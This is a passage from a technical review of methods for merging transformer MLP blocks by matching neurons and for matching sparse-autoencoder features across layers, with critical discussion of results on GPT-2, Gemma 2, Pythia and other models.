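| Vision transformer, accuracy in % | 80.3 | 4 of 12 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 56% |
| | | 6 of 12 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 20% |
| | | 11 of 12 | 39.0 | 58.1 | 46% |
| GPT-2 Large, perplexity (lower is better) | 16.16 | 12 of 36 | 17.39 | 17.27 | 10% |
| | | 18 of 36 | 19.01 | 18.66 | 12% |
| | | 35 of 36 | 23.02 | 21.31 | 25% |
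| Translation, BLEU | 35.8 | 4 of 12 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 12% |
| | | 6 of 12 | 32.8 | 33.2 | 13% |
| | | 10 of 12 | 29.3 | 30.1 | 12% |

(For the last row, the paper gives 11 blocks removed. But the encoder and decoder each keep one merged block, which makes 10.)

The unmerged GPT-2 is a fair baseline because it was also fine-tuned on Wikitext-103, the text used for the test. Removing a third of the blocks reduced storage to 78% of the original for the vision transformer, 80% for GPT-2 and 89% for the translation model. Storing the merged models at 8-bit precision reduced these figures to 20%, 22% and 51% without changing the scores.

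Matching helped in all nine comparisons, but the benefit was small in the two language models. When one third of the feed-forward layers were removed, GPT-2's perplexity rose by 1.11 with matching and by 1.23 without it. The benefit was largest when all the feed-forward layers were merged into one, at least for GPT-2 and the vision transformer.

A possible reason is that averaging unrelated vectors makes them shorter. If k vectors of length 1 all have cosine s with each other, their average has length

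√((1 + (k − 1)s) / k)

For unrelated vectors, s is zero and the average has length 0.28 for 13 blocks and 0.17 for 36. If matching raised s to, for illustration, 0.2, the lengths would be 0.51 and 0.47. Unmatched averages keep shrinking as more blocks are merged, while matched ones level off. The shrinkage affects the output twice, because both the read and write vectors get shorter. In a ReLU block without biases, vectors at 0.17 of their original length would produce an output at about 3% of its original strength, so fine-tuning would start from a block that does almost nothing.

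### How much depends on the window and the anchor

Verma, Murray and Duh also tested whether their choice of window and anchor mattered. With a third of the blocks removed, they fine-tuned three randomly chosen windows as well as the one that scored best before fine-tuning. For the original window, they also tried the middle and the last block as the anchor.

| Model | Chosen window | Three other windows | Middle anchor | Last anchor |
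|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, accuracy in % | 79.2 | 78.5, 78.9, 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, perplexity | 17.3 | 17.1, 17.3, 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Translation, BLEU | 33.6 | 33.1, 33.8, 33.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

In each model, at least one random window did better than the chosen one. The translation model has only four windows of this size, so the test presumably covered all of them. Two of the three alternatives beat the original choice. Before fine-tuning, the choice of window had seemed important, because merging certain ranges of layers clearly preserved more of the model's performance.

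In GPT-2 and the translation model, matching had a smaller effect than the choice of window. Matching improved GPT-2's perplexity by 0.12, while the matched windows differed from each other by up to 1.2. In the translation model, matching gained 0.3 BLEU, while the windows differed by 0.8. The paper gives one value per setting, without error ranges, so neither gain is convincing on its own. The evidence is clearer for the vision transformer, where the unmatched merge reached 77.8%, below all six of the matched versions in the table.

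The comparison with all blocks merged is probably the most informative for GPT-2, because there is no window to choose. Matching lowered perplexity from 23.02 to 21.31, a much larger drop than at one third. However, these matches connect the first layer with layers up to 35 away, so they provide little information about adjacent layers.

The choice of anchor made almost no difference to the scores, which Verma, Murray and Duh take as a sign that the alignment is reliable. It may be, but three quite different groupings of neurons could also reach similar scores after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. Comparing the groupings directly would show whether the three anchors produced the same ones.

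### Does a successful merge mean that the neurons correspond?

GPT-2 can lose a third of its MLP blocks and get only slightly worse, but fine-tuning accounts for much of this, so these results do not establish that adjacent blocks contain largely the same neurons. In the paper's plots of scores before fine-tuning, the merged vision transformers reach an accuracy of around 50% at best, compared with 79.2% afterwards. The GPT-2 losses in these plots start at roughly 4, a perplexity of about 55, which fine-tuning reduced to about 17.

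A transformer can evidently learn to use one MLP block at many depths without any neuron matching. Verma, Murray and Duh cite experiments by Pires and colleagues, who trained translation models with a single MLP block shared by all encoder layers from the start, so there were no separate blocks to match. When they made this block wider, the models could outperform standard transformers with the same number of parameters. A merged model may likewise be learning to use its shared block at several depths during fine-tuning, whatever its original blocks had in common.

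Verma, Murray and Duh also report that merging outperformed a strong layer-pruning baseline. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching either, because a merged model still runs an MLP block in every layer, while a pruned model runs fewer layers. That alone could explain the difference in performance.

The unmatched merges are therefore the right comparison, because they have the same architecture, original weights and amount of fine-tuning, and differ only in the order of the neurons. Even when all 36 blocks were averaged with their neurons in arbitrary order, GPT-2 recovered to a perplexity of 23.02 after fine-tuning. Only the further improvement to 21.31 is evidence that the matching found corresponding neurons. A comparison before fine-tuning would isolate the effect of matching better, but the paper only plots those results for each window and doesn't report the numbers.

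The improvement shows that some orders of the neurons are better than others, which would not be true if the blocks had nothing in common. It might come from a few hundred good pairs among 5,120 or from thousands of weak ones, so it doesn't show that most neurons have a partner.

The pairs may also share less than their correlation suggests. The months neuron and the "page" neuron in the section on similarity measures had a correlation of 0.79 before the ReLU, mainly because "the" and "of" pushed both inputs far below zero. Averaging such a pair preserves what they share, so the merged neuron still outputs zero on "the" and "of". This could help the model and give fine-tuning a better starting point, even though the two neurons detect different things.

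Verma, Murray and Duh suggest that the similarity between MLP outputs, visible as regions in their CKA maps, may help explain why the blocks merge so well. If this similarity were decisive, windows outside these regions should do clearly worse, but after fine-tuning the random windows did about as well as the chosen one. This test is not conclusive because it covered only three windows per model, and 13-layer windows in GPT-2 often overlap.

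### Gated models

All three models above have ungated MLP blocks, so these results do not show how much matching helps in a gated model. It might help less, because the method maximises signed correlation and would miss corresponding neurons whose activations have opposite signs. One could test this by merging a SwiGLU model's blocks without matching, with signed matching and with matching that corrects the signs, then comparing the results.

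### Later work on merging and sharing layers

Most later methods for merging or sharing layers within one language model do not match neurons. An exception is Lamaakal's compression method, which stores the differences between reordered layers. Unlike Verma, Murray and Duh, he matches each layer to the already reordered layer before it, so pairing mistakes could accumulate with depth. He also stores a complete layer at regular intervals, which stops errors in the predicted weights from building up.

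On Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, this reached a perplexity of 15.95 at 4.2 bits per parameter. AWQ, a standard method that treats each layer separately, reached 16.25 at the same size. At 2.8 bits, this approach reached 16.40, compared with 17.30 for the nearest competing method, which used 2.9 bits. The permutations take up 5.4% of the total space in one breakdown.

Lamaakal reports that the full gain requires the matching, which also makes adjacent layers easier to predict from each other. This is more direct evidence of correspondence than a fine-tuned merge, because the prediction error depends on how similar the matched weights are. But the evidence is still about averages, and it covers attention heads as well as neurons. To save time, the main experiments used an approximate matching instead of the optimal one.

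Other methods keep whole neurons, so they do not need to pair them. *Layer as Puzzle Pieces* (2025) merges adjacent layers by concatenation, with a fixed ratio that determines how many parameters to preserve. A block's output is a sum over its neurons, so one block can hold neurons from both layers in any order. But each neuron kept from one layer takes a position that a neuron from the other could have used, whereas averaging combines a neuron from each layer in a single position.

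Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025), in *FFN Fusion*, keep all the neurons and run successive MLP blocks in parallel to save time. Write F₁ and F₂ for what two blocks add to the stream. Run one after the other, they produce

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

and in parallel they produce

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x)

The second expression is a single block that contains the neurons of both. It omits only the effect of the first block's output on the second, which is the coupling between their neurons. Bercovich and colleagues find that this omission often reduces accuracy only slightly, particularly for sequences of MLP blocks that remain after they remove the attention blocks between them. The direct coupling between adjacent MLP blocks apparently matters little overall there, even if some pairs of neurons have large virtual weights. The blocks need not be similar, since two blocks can run in parallel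 without having any neurons in common.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) groups layers by whole-layer similarity (CKA or cosine) and keeps one layer from each group. Brief training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model, then repairs some of the damage. Because the method doesn't average layers, it doesn't need to match neurons. Compared with three methods that work on adjacent pairs of layers, it had the best perplexity on ten of thirteen models.

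The paper's reason for comparing non-adjacent layers is that they have 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs as adjacent layers. But a model with 32 layers also has 15 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones (465 and 31). If the paper's figures are simple counts, a given adjacent pair may be at least as likely to be highly similar as a non-adjacent one. It still makes sense to consider all pairs for merging, because a layer's best match may well be further away.

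In *Share Your Attention* (2025), the layers in a group share a set of basic matrices, and each layer combines them with its own coefficients. The method doesn't match neurons, so it would have the same problem as averaging if it were used on MLP weights, because two blocks with the same neurons in different orders have quite different matrices. Reordering the neurons first would probably help.

Models that share weights across layers from the start of training don't need neuron matching, because neuron 17 is the same neuron in every layer that uses a shared MLP block. Recent examples are mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP block into many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to send each token to a few of them. In *Meta Expert* (2026), layers share a pool of experts, but each layer can keep its own attention weights.

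*Tying the Loop* (2026) tests three degrees of sharing in the 28 middle layers of a mixture-of-experts model. In the loosest version, the layers share only their experts, and each layer has its own attention block and router. The paper measures both the model's loss and how often layers with shared experts make the same routing decisions, to separate how well the model predicts from whether its tied layers behave alike. This distinction also applies to merged blocks. Two layers with exactly the same neurons still receive different inputs, so a neuron that is active on a token in one layer may be inactive on it in the next.

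## Matching sparse autoencoder features from their weights

Researchers who trace concepts through the layers usually match SAE features rather than neurons. Balagansky and colleagues (ICLR 2025) proposed SAE Match, the first method for pairing the features of adjacent layers by solving an assignment problem on the SAE weights.

SAE Match takes two SAEs of equal width, one on the residual stream after layer t and one after layer t + 1. It looks for the one-to-one pairing of their features that minimizes the total squared distance between paired features' weights. Unlike matching by activations, this requires no text. Later studies also match SAEs that differ in something other than depth. For example, *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses one-to-one matching to compare SAEs trained under different conditions.

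### Folding the threshold into the weights

The SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues matched come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their nonlinearity is JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.9 gives 0 and an input of 2.1 gives 2.1. The threshold is part of what a feature does, but comparing only encoder and decoder vectors ignores it. Balagansky and colleagues therefore fold it into the weights. For a feature with encoder vector r, bias b and decoder vector w, folding means replacing

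r by r/θ, b by b/θ, w by θw, and θ by 1

Folding changes the input to the nonlinearity from z = r · x + b to z/θ. This exceeds the new threshold of 1 exactly when z exceeds θ, so the feature fires on the same tokens as before. When it fires, it still contributes (z/θ)(θw) = zw to the reconstruction. For example, a feature with θ = 2, w = (1, 0) and z = 6 adds (6, 0) before folding. After folding, its activation is 3 and its decoder vector is (2, 0), so it still adds (6, 0).

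The folded decoder vector is what the feature adds when its input is right at the threshold. Folding also removes an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling r, b and θ while halving w changes the weights but not the function the feature computes, and the folded weights stay the same.

The distance between feature i in the earlier layer and feature j in the later one is then, up to a constant factor,

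‖rᵢ/θᵢ − r′ⱼ/θ′ⱼ‖² + (bᵢ/θᵢ − b′ⱼ/θ′ⱼ)² + ‖θᵢwᵢ − θ′ⱼw′ⱼ‖²

Balagansky and colleagues argue that folding helps because residual stream vectors get longer with depth. The average threshold grows with them, while the unfolded decoder vectors have similar lengths in every layer. Folded vectors reflect the real size of the activations without requiring measurements on text.

### What folding costs

Folding can also produce worse pairs. Take two features in each layer, with decoder vectors of length 1:

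| | Decoder direction | Threshold | Folded decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| A2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 4 | (3.2, 2.4) |
| B1 | (1, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) |
| B2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |

Going by direction, A1 belongs with B1 and A2 with B2. But the folded distances favour the opposite pairing:

| Pairing | Cosines | Total squared distance, unfolded | Total squared distance, folded |
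|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1, A2–B2 | 1 and 0.96 | 0.08 | 9 + 4.64 = 13.64 |
| A1–B2, A2–B1 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 + 9 = 12.2 |

The folded optimum gives up two nearly parallel pairs because their thresholds differ. In a complete matching, minimising the total squared distance between folded decoders is the same as maximising the sum of

θᵢ θ′ⱼ cos(wᵢ, w′ⱼ)

for decoder vectors of length 1. This sum tends to be largest when features with high thresholds are matched to each other, so B1, with a threshold of 5, goes to A2 rather than A1.

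The formula also casts some doubt on the reason for folding. If every threshold in the later layer doubles, every score doubles too, and the best pairing stays the same. The overall growth of the residual stream therefore can't affect which decoders are matched, and folding can change the pairing only if thresholds differ within a layer.

Overall growth in the thresholds affects the balance between encoders and decoders. If all thresholds are 5, folding multiplies the decoder inner products by 25 and divides the encoder ones by 25. Balagansky and colleagues found that between layers 19 and 20, matching by encoders alone worked poorly, but matching by decoders alone worked about as well as using both. So folding may help partly by making the encoders count for less. Comparing folded and unfolded matching using only decoders would test this.

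Encoders may match poorly because an encoder vector has to detect its feature without responding to the other features active on the same token, so its direction depends on the rest of the dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves a result about reduced training data, assuming that the best matching is unique for both encoders and decoders and beats every other matching by a fixed margin. Two SAEs from different layers may well not meet this condition.

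Matching by cosine similarity avoids the trade-off between direction and scale. The same research group switched to it in its next paper, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025). They match each feature to the one whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own, and let several features share a match.

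Cao, Do and Thai (*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, 2026) used both measures to match features between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, then asked a language model whether the paired features had similar meanings. The answer was yes for 66.2% of pairs matched by cosine and 55.6% of pairs matched by scaled decoder distance.

However, unlike the original, their version of SAE Match uses only decoders, replaces the threshold with the feature's smallest positive activation, and takes the nearest neighbour instead of solving an assignment. Under squared distance, the nearest neighbour is often just a short vector. In the example above, A1 and A2 would both match B2. A complete assignment avoids this problem, so the comparison may understate how well the original method works.

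### Tests on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using SAEs with about 16,000 features each. Folded matching gave smaller distances than unfolded matching, but this was bound to happen because folded matching minimises the distance between folded weights, and that is the distance they measured.

Two other tests are more informative. In the first, Balagansky and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of matched features and had it label each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". The descriptions were short ones written by GPT-4o and came from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features. Each experiment used about 1,600 judgements, covering 100 paths through 16 layers. In the second test, they computed a matching score, the probability that paired features fire together. Folding improved the results of both tests.

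Pairs with smaller distances tended to have more similar descriptions. Balagansky and colleagues list several pairs from layers 19 and 20. One matches a feature for the achievements of sports players with one for players' performance statistics. Another matches a feature for linguistic structures with one for historical events and timelines, evidently because the assignment had to give each of them a match.

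A distance cutoff could remove such pairs, but it would have to differ for each pair of layers. The plots of folded decoder distances extend to 0.01 for layers 11 and 12, 0.04 for layers 19 and 20, and 0.1 for layers 23 and 24. This is another drawback of folding, since cosines stay on the same scale at every depth.

In the early layers, GPT-4o mini labeled almost no pairs "same". The share began to rise only after layer 10, so GPT-4o mini at least did not approve pairs indiscriminately. The matching score was also low in the early layers but not zero, so some features whose descriptions looked unrelated did fire together. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that features there may each have several meanings, which a one-line description can't capture.

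They also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring how well matched features approximate the next layer's activations and following four features from layer 10 to layer 28. This suggests the method can be applied to other models, but four features are too few to estimate how often matched features have the same meaning.

### Differences in L0

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to differences in the SAEs' L0, the average number of features active on a token. The SAEs for layers 0 to 5 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. Any permutation between layers 2 and 3 must therefore match, on average, at least 82 of the 141 active features in layer 2 to inactive features in layer 3.

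When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the matched features approximated the next layer considerably better. But L0 can't be the whole explanation, because the share of "same" labels stays near zero until about layer 10, even though the L0 values from layer 5 to layer 10 are all between 68 and 77.

L0 also matters even when it is similar in both layers. Balagansky and colleagues matched layers 20 and 21 using SAEs at five levels of sparsity, and approximated the next layer best at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active features, the SAEs reconstruct the activations less well. With more than 100, they suggest, there are too many features to match accurately, and poor matches add noise. Methods without matching showed no such peak, which supports this explanation. But this result comes from one pair of layers in one model, and the best L0 may be different for a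 larger dictionary. It is safer to use SAEs with similar L0 values and repeat the matching at a second level of sparsity.

### Composing matches over several layers

To follow a feature from layer A to layer C, one can match the two layers directly or combine the matches through a layer B in between:

P⁽ᴬ→ᶜ⁾ ≈ P⁽ᴮ→ᶜ⁾ P⁽ᴬ→ᴮ⁾

Balagansky and colleagues tried both direct and composed matching, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20 and matching to all later layers. The similarity of the matched features' descriptions declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Composed matches worked reasonably well over short distances, especially in later layers, but were worse than direct ones over longer distances.

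Errors accumulate when matches are composed, because after one wrong match the path follows a different feature. If each match is correct 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 33% of five-step paths are entirely correct. Direct matching requires only one match, but the directions it compares may have become less similar.

Cao and colleagues found that direct matching did much better than composed matching between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2. With their version of SAE Match, the matched features had similar meanings in 22.2% of direct matches and 6.8% of composed ones. Matching by cosine gave 20.0% and 7.8%. Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma-2-2B, their version of SAE Match did better with composition (11.2% against 6.6%), although both figures are low.

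Composition is still useful for tracing because it gives the intermediate stages as well as the end points. If matching the first and last layers directly gives a different feature, at least one result is wrong, and each step is worth checking.

### Features that the residual stream carries forward

A more basic problem is that the SAEs in these tests read the residual stream, which carries features forward from one layer to the next. Suppose a feature with direction (1, 0, 0) puts the stream at (10, 0, 0), and the next layer adds (0, 1, 0). The stream is now (10, 1, 0), and its cosine similarity with the previous state is 0.995. An SAE for either layer needs a feature with direction (1, 0, 0), and SAE Match will pair the two even though the new layer contributed nothing to the match. If the layer had added nothing to the stream, both SAEs would have been trained on the same vectors, and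 we would expect the best matches, apart from differences from random initialization.

This situation seems common in real models. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) measured the cosine between the residual stream vectors of adjacent layers over 10 million tokens and found that it was higher in larger models. Matches may therefore improve with model size even if the blocks have no more in common.

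*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) studied a feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that strongly affects the model's behaviour. Nearby layers had features with very similar decoder vectors. Adding the layer 28 feature's decoder vector to the residual stream in earlier layers had a comparable effect, as one would expect if the stream carries the vector forward.

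Balagansky and colleagues ran a test that might seem to answer this objection. They encoded the stream after layer t, moved each activation to the matched feature, and decoded with the SAE of layer t + 1:

x̂⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = W_dec⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ P f⁽ᵗ⁾ + b_dec⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾

They then replaced the output of layer t + 1 with this vector, so that the model skipped the layer. From layer 10 onwards, the prediction loss rose only slightly.

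They also report the "explained variance" of the approximation, with the formula

Var(x̂⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) / Var(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)

As printed, this ratio is the unexplained share, which is 0 for a perfect approximation. But they consistently treat higher values as better, so the plotted values are presumably 1 minus the ratio. Cao and colleagues use the same measure and include the "1 −" in their formula.

SAE Match did no better than a simpler method that uses no matching. The simpler method encodes the stream after layer t, decodes it with the same SAE, and uses the result as the output of layer t + 1. It approximated the next layer better than SAE Match in the early layers and about equally well in later ones. SAE Match also had the higher loss in the experiment on sparsity at layers 20 and 21. The model can skip a late layer with little increase in loss because the stream changes little there.

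The test shows that matched features have similar decoder vectors in later layers, because replacing thousands of decoder vectors with unrelated ones would ruin the reconstruction. It does not show that matching captures anything the skipped layer does.

In a further experiment, Balagansky and colleagues replaced only the decoder vectors whose matches had a distance below a cutoff, and kept the old vectors for the rest. Lower cutoffs generally gave a better approximation, and the researchers conclude that small distances indicate similar meanings. But a lower cutoff also means fewer replacements, and with no replacements the method is the same as decoding the previous layer's state, except for the bias. The result is therefore also consistent with replacement making the approximation worse, or at best making no difference.

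A match due to carry-over is a correct answer if the question is how long a concept stays in the stream. It is not evidence that two MLP blocks do similar work, and it reveals little about what the later block adds. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, identified 38,125 cases in Pythia-160M, a small language model, in which removing an MLP-output feature strongly changed a feature in the resulting stream. In 88.0% of these cases, the changed feature had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both the MLP feature and the earlier stream feature involved, so a cutoff of 0.7 would have missed that 88.0%.

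### Matching features of the MLP output

An SAE on the MLP output sees only what one block adds, so the stream can't carry its features into the next layer's SAE directly. If carry-over explains much of the success of decoder matching, it should work less well here. Cao and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used residual stream SAEs for GPT-2 and MLP-output SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and sampled 100 features for each pair of layers. A language model described each feature from the tokens that activated it and then judged whether the descriptions of the paired features were similar. The share of similar pairs was:

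| Method | GPT-2, residual stream, layers 5 and 6 | Gemma-2-2B, MLP output, layers 12 and 13 | Gemma-2-2B, MLP output, layers 0 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Match (their version) | 55.6% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Decoder cosine | 66.2% | 20.4% | 8.4% |
| Their own method | 68.2% | 58.6% | 34.8% |

Both decoder methods did much worse on the MLP outputs, as expected if the objection is right. However, the first two columns also differ in model, layers and SAE type, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of carry-over. Isolating it would require residual stream and MLP-output SAEs for the same layers of the same model.

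In the last two columns, which use the same model and type of SAE, decoder cosine found more than twice as many similar pairs between adjacent layers as between the first and last layers. Adjacent MLP blocks seem to write some of the same things in similar directions, but by these figures this holds for a minority of features.

Cao and colleagues' method compares the contexts in which features fire. For each feature, it collects the 500 tokens with the highest activations and looks up the model's activation vectors for these tokens in one of the two layers. Each feature becomes a cloud of points in the same space, and optimal transport gives the distance between two clouds. Most of the improvement comes simply from using activations. Replacing each cloud with its weighted average still produced 55.2% similar pairs in layers 12 and 13, close to the 58.6% for the full method.

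This method may also score high because the language model judges features by the tokens that activate them, which is the same information the method uses to match them. The methods barely differed on another measure. When Cao and colleagues replaced features in layer 13 with their partners from layer 12, the prediction loss was about 2.748 for every method, perhaps because the sampled features make up only a small part of the block's output.

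Taken at face value, the results suggest that many pairs of features from neighbouring MLP blocks fire in similar contexts but write in different directions. Such pairs are useful for finding where the model processes a concept, but poor candidates for merging.

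## Tracing what the MLP block adds to the next layer's features

A feature that the residual stream carries forward has an obvious partner in the previous layer. But each layer also adds to the stream, and a feature that depends on this addition may have several sources, none of them similar to it. Write x for the stream before a layer, a for the output of its attention block and m for the output of its MLP block. The stream after the layer is x + a + m. Take an SAE feature of this later stream, the target, with encoder vector r and bias b. Its input is

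r · (x + a + m) + b = r · x + r · a + r · m + b

If r · x alone is large enough to activate the target, the residual stream has carried the feature over. If r · m alone is large enough, the MLP block has written it. If neither is large enough alone but their sum is, the stream and the MLP block produce the feature jointly. The attention block can also write features.

Suppose the target's encoder and decoder vectors are both (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and it has no bias and a threshold of 4. The earlier stream contains a feature with decoder vector (1, 0, 0), and the MLP output contains one with decoder vector (0, 1, 0). Both features have an activation of 5.

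| Active features | Target's input | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Stream feature only | 3 | 0 |
| MLP feature only | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Each source has a cosine of 0.6 with the target, so a search with a cutoff of 0.7 finds neither. Their sum, (5, 5, 0), has a cosine of 0.85 with the target.

One feature can also affect many later ones. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) set 4,065 layer 5 features to zero, one at a time, in a transformer trained on data from single cells instead of text, and measured the effects in layers 6, 11 and 17. On average, removing one feature clearly changed 343 later features, or about 114 per layer. A one-to-one matching could record at most one of these effects in each layer, though language models may be less densely connected.

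### Features that persist, appear and combine

Balcells and colleagues looked for features in GPT-2 Small that had a near-identical partner in an adjacent layer. In their terms, a feature "passes through" if its activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature in the next layer. It "disappears" if it has no such partner in the next layer, and it "appears" if it has none in the previous layer. A feature for the word "panic" passed through from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

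These shares depend on the cutoff of 0.95. To choose it, an experimenter looked at random pairs and judged from GPT-3.5's descriptions whether the two features meant the same thing. The descriptions were often wrong. In one pair with a correlation of 0.99, GPT-3.5 described the earlier feature as words related to padding or cushioning and the later one as objects with flat surfaces, but the earlier one responds to "pad" and "pads". Errors like this make matching features look different and could have pushed the cutoff too high.

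The share of features with a match in the adjacent layer also varies between models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compared decoder vectors in a single-cell model and found matches for only 2–3% of features.

A feature might seem to disappear only because the next layer's SAE fails to represent it. In that case, its direction should remain in the part of the stream that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues projected this remainder onto the earlier layer's decoder vectors and found no sign of the missing features. They suggest that these features may have split or merged with others.

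Some new features seem to combine earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues searched for later features with exactly two earlier partners whose necessity was at least 0.999, meaning that the later feature almost never fires unless both partners do. They read these as approximate AND gates. For example, a layer 2 feature for lamb requires one layer 1 feature for animals, specifically sheep, and another for the word "Lamb". They used sufficiency to find OR gates in the same way. For example, a layer 2 feature for the word "currently" almost always fires when either of two layer 1 features for current states or events does.

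However, necessity alone doesn't establish an AND gate, which must also fire whenever both inputs do. If the two earlier features fire together on 1,000 tokens and the later one fires only on 100 of those, both necessities are 1, but the later feature does not fire on the other 900, where an AND gate would. Similarly, a feature with two sufficient partners may fire without either, which an OR gate would not do.

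All these measures are correlational, so Balcells and colleagues also tested causation. They set an earlier feature to zero, added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that nothing else changed, and measured the effect on the later feature. They sampled ten feature pairs for each combination of layer pair and similarity range. On average, the effect grew with all four similarity measures, though the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. The test can miss causes, because if two earlier features are each enough to activate a later one, removing only one of them changes nothing.

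### Finding the nearest source

The SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used read only the residual stream, so they could not distinguish features written by the MLP block from those written by attention. Laptev and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2025, added SAEs on the outputs of both blocks. For each target, they find the feature with the highest decoder cosine in the previous stream, in the MLP output and in the attention output. The three cosines suggest where the target came from:

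| Cosine with previous stream | Cosine with MLP or attention output | Their term | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated | Carried over |
| High | High | Processed | Changed by a block |
| Low | High | Newborn | Written by a block |
| Low | Low | – | Unexplained |

The cutoffs for "high" and "low" differ between layers. Matching runs backwards, from the target to its possible sources. Repeating the search layer by layer gives a flow graph of one feature's possible history through the model.

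One such graph starts from a particle physics feature in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. In layer 7, the graph's feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the nearest feature in the previous residual stream and 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and classification. In layer 17, the similarities are 0.48 with the stream feature and 0.79 with an MLP feature about gauge theories. Laptev and colleagues think the MLP block added to an existing feature in both layers, shifting it first towards measurement and then towards theory.

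The layer 7 feature could equally be newborn, since a similarity of 0.3 is low. In the steering experiments, each graph ended where the cosine with the previous stream fell below 0.5. That rule would stop this graph at layer 17. Without a cutoff, the search always returns a feature, and in layer 0 that feature is for neglect or care in family relationships.

To check the classification against activations, Laptev and colleagues took 250 texts from each of four datasets, chose five tokens per text and recorded which of each active target's three matches were also active. The groups' cosines generally differed as expected. For example, targets with only an active MLP match tended to have a high cosine with the MLP feature and a low one with the stream. But the largest group had no active match, which the researchers suggest may be due to sporadic activations or matching errors. The same feature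 could also fall into different groups on different tokens, so its origin depends partly on context.

In Gemma 2 2B, the share of target features whose only active match was in the previous stream grew from about layer 16 on, and the share whose only active match was in the MLP fell after layer 18. This suggests that late layers write fewer new features, whereas Balcells and colleagues found that more features appeared and disappeared in the late layers of GPT-2. The models may differ, but the two studies also define new features differently. A feature that becomes slightly more specific may fall below a correlation of 0.95 and count as new for Balcells and colleagues, while Laptev and colleagues would count it as carried over because its nearest match is still active.

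In SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the trend across layers was similar, but attention matches were much more common. Laptev and colleagues suspect that the attention SAEs they trained for Gemma were not good enough. A poor SAE on one block can make that block look unimportant.

They also compared nearest-decoder matching with one-to-one permutations like those of SAE Match. Between layers 14 and 15, the nearest decoder vectors approximated the next layer better than any permutation did. Folding barely affected the quality of the permutation itself, except when they included the encoder biases. It did help to rescale the activations after matching.

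### Removing and amplifying the matches

Laptev and colleagues then tested whether removing a match switches the target off. They chose 35 texts, five tokens per text and up to 25 features per token in each of layers 6, 12 and 18. For each feature with an active match, they subtracted the match's contribution from the stream or from the block's output and ran the rest of the layer. They measured the effect as

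1 − (new activation / old activation)

so a drop from 8 to 2 scores 0.75. Removing the nearest match switched off the target much more often than removing a random choice from the five nearest. The order of the cosines is therefore informative, even among similar candidates.

Matches in the previous stream had the largest effect, partly because of how the method works. If a match has an activation of 6 and a cosine of 0.95 with the target, subtracting it removes 5.7 units along the target's decoder direction. The result confirms that the stream carries the feature, which the cosine already made likely.

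When a target had several active matches, removing one had less effect, and switching the target off usually required removing all of them. Even then, the target often stayed active, so it must have had causes other than the three matches.

Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs to steer a model, changing its output by strengthening or weakening features. To suppress scientific topics, they started with ten features and used the graphs to find related ones in other layers. The model continued a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini rated each continuation for topic and coherence. Weakening related features across several layers worked better than weakening only the original ten, and the result depended less on the strength of the intervention.

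This is useful for steering but only weak evidence that the matches are right, because the multi-layer version changed more features and the researchers had kept only those whose descriptions fitted the topic. When they strengthened features instead, doing so in several layers typically made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

Flow graphs can also suggest explanations for odd results. Earlier researchers had found that strongly amplifying a layer 12 feature for London made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. In the feature's flow graph, many matches in earlier layers concern fashion. But Laptev and colleagues already knew the result when they looked at the graph, and using a graph to predict such a side effect in advance would be more convincing.

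### Searching for joint effects

Droste and colleagues searched for triples of features, written s + u → t, because pairwise matching can't identify a target that two dissimilar features activate together. The state feature s comes from the stream before a layer, the update feature u from the output of that layer's MLP block, and the target t from the stream after the layer. Their main experiment covers the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M. At each of the three places, they trained an SAE with 33,024 features, 100 of which are active per token.

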